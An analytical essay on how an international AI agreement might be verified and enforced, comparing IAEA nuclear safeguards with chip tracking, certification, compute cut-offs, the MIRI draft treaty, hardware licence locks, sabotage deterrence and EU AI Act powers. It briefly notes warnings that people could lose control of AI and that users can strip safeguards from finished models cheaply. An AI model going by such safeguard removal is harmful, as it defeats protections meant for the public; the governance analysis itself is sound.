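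Under paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement, the Board may report a state when the Agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. Such a failure is unusual enough in nuclear inspections to be alarming. If tests can never show that an AI model is harmless, inspectors under an AI agreement that copied this rule would face the same failure with every advanced model, and governments would learn very little from a report. An AI agency would do better to base its findings on things it can measure, such as how many chips a company used and for how long.

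Hatz describes a study of arms control that also concludes that checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on hardware. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. But Belfield points out that many steps in making them each depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group have between six and 59 manufacturers each. It may therefore be easier to track chips as they leave the factory than to find them afterwards.

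An AI agency would also have to persuade governments without giving away secrets. In February 1993 the IAEA showed its Board satellite pictures of North Korea's waste sites, which revealed little that could help anyone build a bomb. But to prove that a model could help design a biological weapon, inspectors might have to show what it had produced. Companies would also object to sharing their methods. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons partly to protect commercial information. Belfield describes one method that would reveal less, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips and treats a late reply as a sign that the chip is busy with undeclared work.

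### What a finding is worth without a penalty

Belfield disagrees with critics who say the IAEA has already failed as a model. He writes that most assessments find it "remarkably successful" at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. He is right about safeguards agreements, which nearly every non-nuclear state has accepted. The monitoring record is more mixed. Ordinary inspections were the first to expose only one of the six states the Board reported, North Korea. The other five were exposed by a war, an exile group, an Israeli air strike and the admissions of Romania and Libya.

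Inspectors were better at following up on these disclosures. They investigated an exile group's allegations about Iran and documented a list of breaches. They later measured Iran's enriched uranium precisely enough for other governments to judge how close the country was to a bomb. France, Germany and the United Kingdom cited that stockpile when they restored UN sanctions in 2025. An AI agency could similarly investigate and document claims leaked by a company's staff, which might otherwise remain unverified.

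Inspectors can also show that an accusation is false. In 2003 the IAEA correctly reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, although its findings did not prevent the invasion. If the United States accused a Chinese company of a secret training run, or China accused an American one, a credible inspection could stop a false accusation from setting off a race.

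Wasil and colleagues compare the IAEA with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union violated the convention for years with a large secret programme, and defectors, not the treaty's own procedures, exposed the programme. The IAEA also missed Iraq's programme, but governments had an existing agency to strengthen afterwards, and they gave its inspectors better methods and wider access.

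The main argument against an agency that can only report is that it may create false confidence. Before 1991, inspectors' reports on declared material at Tuwaitha were accurate, but they gave other governments little reason to suspect the enrichment work nearby. An AI company could likewise use a favourable inspection of one data centre to reassure customers and lawmakers while training a more dangerous model elsewhere.

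The IAEA later found a partial remedy in its reports on Iran, which treated declared and undeclared material separately. An AI agency could likewise distinguish the models and chips it had examined from those it knew nothing about, though governments might still quote only the reassuring part.

An agency can also lose access because of its reports, as the IAEA did after its Board reported on Iran in 2006. The United States or China could exclude AI inspectors with less fear of the consequences than Iran had.

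Between those two countries, though, a finding could be useful even if it didn't lead to punishment. Each would want to know whether the other was keeping to an agreement before it continued to limit its own companies. At the UN in September 2026, Altman and Amodei called for global cooperation and warned that people could lose control of AI systems (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)). If both governments shared that fear, inspections could reassure each that it would not fall behind by holding back. If either thought it could win by cheating, a finding made before the training run finished would at least warn the other.

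## Ways to enforce an AI agreement without relying on the Security Council

Researchers have designed penalties for violations of an AI agreement that would not need a Security Council resolution, but they have worked out the technical side in more detail than the politics. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers chip tracking and inspections but not the institution that would penalise violators. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed how to respond to confirmed non-compliance as a topic for future work.

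To compare the designs, suppose an international AI agency reports that a company in the United States or China is training a model on 20,000 advanced chips without declaring it. The training run has lasted three weeks and needs five more. The company's government denies any violation and would veto a Council resolution.

This would be a large run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² arithmetic operations. At that rate, 20,000 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in eight weeks. They would pass the paper's proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations for any training run in about 13 hours.

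| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | A country's AI regulation falls below the agency's standards | The agency withdraws the certificate; governments restrict trade | Loss of export markets and supplies |
| Withholding computing power | A country loses its certificate, or a company breaks its licence | Exporters, cloud companies or countries that host the chips | No new chips, or no access to existing ones |
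| Graduated penalties | A finding that a member has broken the treaty | The treaty's governing council | Closer monitoring, then loss of hardware, then sanctions or referral |
| Automatic penalties | A finding, a complaint or an expired licence | Nobody has to vote for the penalty | Agreed sanctions begin, or chips stop working |
| Threatened sabotage | A rival believes a project is dangerous | Each state for itself | Cyberattacks or military strikes |

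### Certification and access to markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Governments would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. Aviation already works in a similar way. The American regulator can bar a country's airlines if the country does not meet international safety standards, and China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if the licences meet those standards.

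With most agreements, each government hopes that another will punish a violator so that it doesn't have to. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a government that kept trading with the violator would risk losing its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would need political effort to avoid it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows that suppliers can agree on such conditions, but also that a powerful member can get them waived, as the United States did for India.

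In the example, the company's own regulator would investigate first. Trager and colleagues leave inspections of advanced companies to national authorities so that foreign inspectors do not learn the companies' technical secrets. If the regulator did nothing, the organisation could withdraw the country's certificate, and other governments would have to stop importing products made with American or Chinese AI. Doing so would hurt their own businesses and would probably take longer than five weeks. If several large economies refused, the organisation would have to decertify them too or ignore its own rule.

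Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a key market could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the arrangement. Their plan also excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could exempt a training run by taking it over. Certification would put more pressure on smaller countries, which need access to large markets and have less to offer in return.

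### Withholding chips and computing power

Chips are a more direct source of pressure because training the most powerful models takes thousands of them. Belfield proposes letting only compliant countries import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would make random checks.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) compares this kind of enforcement to taxation. Employers withhold tax before they pay wages, and the tax office collects any arrears later. Similarly, built-in limits on chips could prevent some violations, and regulators could respond to others by seizing chips or fining data centres.

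A ban on new chips would not stop the company from using the 20,000 it already has, which could run for several years. It would also put little pressure on the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the country has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance, against about 15 per cent for China. American companies do depend on foreign suppliers. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. But Taiwan relies on American military support and would be unlikely to cut off the United States.

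The United States has already used much of this penalty against China, as it did with its trade ban on Iran. It has restricted sales of advanced chips since October 2022, but the Chinese company DeepSeek still released a model in January 2025 that rivalled leading American ones. By December 2025, American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

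Gomes argues that denying access without offering a supervised alternative drives AI development to places where nobody can monitor it. Belfield's plan partly answers this objection, because countries that accept the agency's rules can buy chips.

Cutting off computers already in use would be faster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that cloud companies can suspend a customer's account or limit the chips it uses. Governments can also act quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how an export licence requirement led a company to disable its models for all users, because it could not restrict access by nationality at short notice. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July 2026. But the requirement came from a government with authority over the company, and in the example, the government with that authority is the one denying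 the violation.

A country could give others some of this power by keeping part of its computing abroad. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers placing American chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promises. The paper's aim is to reassure rivals that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the same arrangement could back a promise to declare training runs.

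The number of chips abroad would have to be large enough to matter but small enough for the government to accept. Patell and Guest also warn that a country with very powerful AI might find the loss trivial or take the chips back by force, though they respond that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack. Governments also seem to dislike depending on another country in this way. Iran, for example, resumed centrifuge work at home despite Russia's offer to share a uranium enrichment plant.

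### Graduated penalties and the 2025 draft treaty

A treaty can also start with mild penalties and add stronger ones. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures and take grave cases to the UN. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights over its use of chemical weapons, four years after Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions on Syria over such attacks.

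An agency with a range of penalties can respond to a small violation without risking the whole agreement. But mild penalties may not change a determined government's behavior, as the IAEA found when it cut North Korea's aid in 1994. If the last step is a referral to the Security Council, a permanent member can still veto action when the agency most needs support. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) concludes from the nuclear record that AI institutions need ways to stop powerful members from shielding themselves.

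Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI draft sets out enforcement in stages:

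1. A member raises a concern. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
2. An Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, may order an inspection. The accused must give inspectors access within 24 hours.
3. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it may require closer monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes.

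On this timetable, inspectors could reach the data centre in about a week. But the Executive Council decides by consensus, and the accused government is one of its two members, so it could block both the inspection and the penalty. No single state can block a finding by the IAEA Board. The draft does not require an accused member to abstain, and such a rule would leave that member's main rival to decide alone.

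The draft uses the veto more effectively before training begins. Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country can stop a declared run by withholding its consent, but this check doesn't cover undeclared runs.

Scher and colleagues defend the council's structure by arguing that no AI agreement could work without the United States and China, and that powerful countries will join only if it suits their interests. The United States and China would also each run their own intelligence effort and receive everything the treaty's technical staff collected. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would still have evidence to act on, but it would have to act alone.

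A member could also withdraw, but it would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers are hard to enforce, citing North Korea's departure from the NPT. Other members have no obvious way, short of force, to make the United States or China surrender its chips.

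Another objection is that a country could quickly break out of a treaty that leaves chips in existence. Scher and colleagues reply that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay a violator by a decade or more, but would also sacrifice the benefits of existing AI. They think strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough to stop rogue states. When they republished the proposal in July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) acknowledged that this political will does not yet exist. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

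### Automatic penalties

An AI treaty could copy the snapback clause that restored UN sanctions on Iran without a new vote. If the treaty's agency reported a violation, a countdown would begin, and agreed penalties would follow unless members voted to stop them. As in Goldschmidt's proposed standing resolution, an agency's finding would trigger the process, rather than one government's complaint.

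A 30-day countdown like Iran's would end five days before the training run in the example. But the JCPOA's dispute process could add 35 days at the start, and the company would then finish the run before the countdown ended.

Patell and Guest compare snapback with a system that would automatically lock or destroy a country's important assets, such as weapons or AI systems, if the country attacked first. They are unsure whether anyone should be able to stop the penalty. A powerful violator might exploit that option, but without it a false alarm could cause disastrous damage. An adversary might also forge evidence to trigger the penalty.

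Even automatic sanctions need governments to carry them out, and Russia has refused to recognise the restored sanctions on Iran. A penalty built into the chips would avoid this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes chips that would periodically need a new cryptographic licence and stop working without one. Scher and colleagues mention a version in which several countries would have to approve the licences. China could then stop an American company's undeclared run, or the United States a Chinese one, by withholding approval.

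Governments are unlikely to give a rival that much power over their AI industries. Either China or the United States could stop the other's chips during an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan. Even the snapback clause covered only Iran. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept their more speculative proposals today.

Enforcement built into hardware also remains largely theoretical, and existing chips would keep working without licences, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Patell and Guest add that a country could train new systems without the agreed locks, although starting again would be expensive.

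### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that needs no agency or vote. It argues that if one state tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that they might begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centres. Because the major powers could all do this to one another, none should expect to succeed in dominating the rest. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

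In the example, the rival government could act before the run ended, but it would have to decide whether stopping one model was worth attacking a country with nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed their nuclear sites. A cyberattack would be less dangerous, but the Stuxnet attack on Natanz did not stop Iran's programme from growing. An attack on the data centre might also come too late if the company had already copied a partly trained model elsewhere.

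*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues, more hopefully, that fear of conflict might be enough to enforce an agreement if political leaders understood that a race to superintelligence endangered all of them. This depends on governments acting rationally and judging one another's projects correctly, and the United States misjudged Iraq's weapons programs in 2003. Researchers also disagree widely about how likely preventive attacks over AI are, according to Patell and Guest, who place Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end.

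Deterrence by sabotage would still benefit from agreements. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries may need early agreements against secret AI projects, because they could not otherwise trust each other not to run them. An agency that tracked chips could help provide that assurance, but after the strikes on Iran's declared plants, governments might hesitate to tell it where their largest data centres are.

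The MIRI draft would set rules for such attacks. Any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take Protective Actions, whether or not the state responsible had joined the treaty. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

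MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict by giving states other options. Scher and colleagues add that no treaty could stop states from defending themselves, and that explicit rules would strengthen deterrence and help prevent abuse.

The draft justifies these attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Self-defence is a weak basis for destroying a data centre before anyone has attacked, and the Charter prevails over other treaties. A country outside the agreement has not consented to its rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online version linked to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

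In the example, the accused government would have promised not to retaliate for an attack on its territory. Its rival could hardly rely on that promise. If the rival attacked without justification, it could probably use its seat on the Executive Council to block a finding against itself.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has powers over AI companies that rival states would be reluctant to give an international agency. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that month that fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Gomes explains that the Act presumes a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a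 level the company in the example would pass in its first week.

If the company were French, France's veto in the Security Council would not protect it from a Commission fine. EU governments do not vote on such fines, though the company could appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has had comparable powers over civil nuclear companies since 1958 under the Euratom treaty. If a company breaks safeguards rules, the Commission can withdraw its nuclear material or put it under outside administration. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration.

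The AI Act has gaps too. It exempts AI built solely for military or national security purposes, and much of the research done before a model reaches the market, so the Commission might have no authority over a secret training run. Gomes adds that users can remove the safeguards from a finished model with very little computing power, well below the level that triggers the Act's main obligations.

EU governments could give the Commission these powers because they already shared a market and courts, and had accepted that EU law overrides national law. The United States and China have no such arrangement. An agency that fined an American company would need American authorities to collect the money, and foreign evaluators might learn secrets that could help China. Trager and colleagues point out that the permanent members share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other states but have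 diverging interests in regulating AI.

The Commission can also exclude a company from a market of about 450 million people. An international agency would have no market to exclude anyone from, so it would have to ask governments to act, including the government it had accused.
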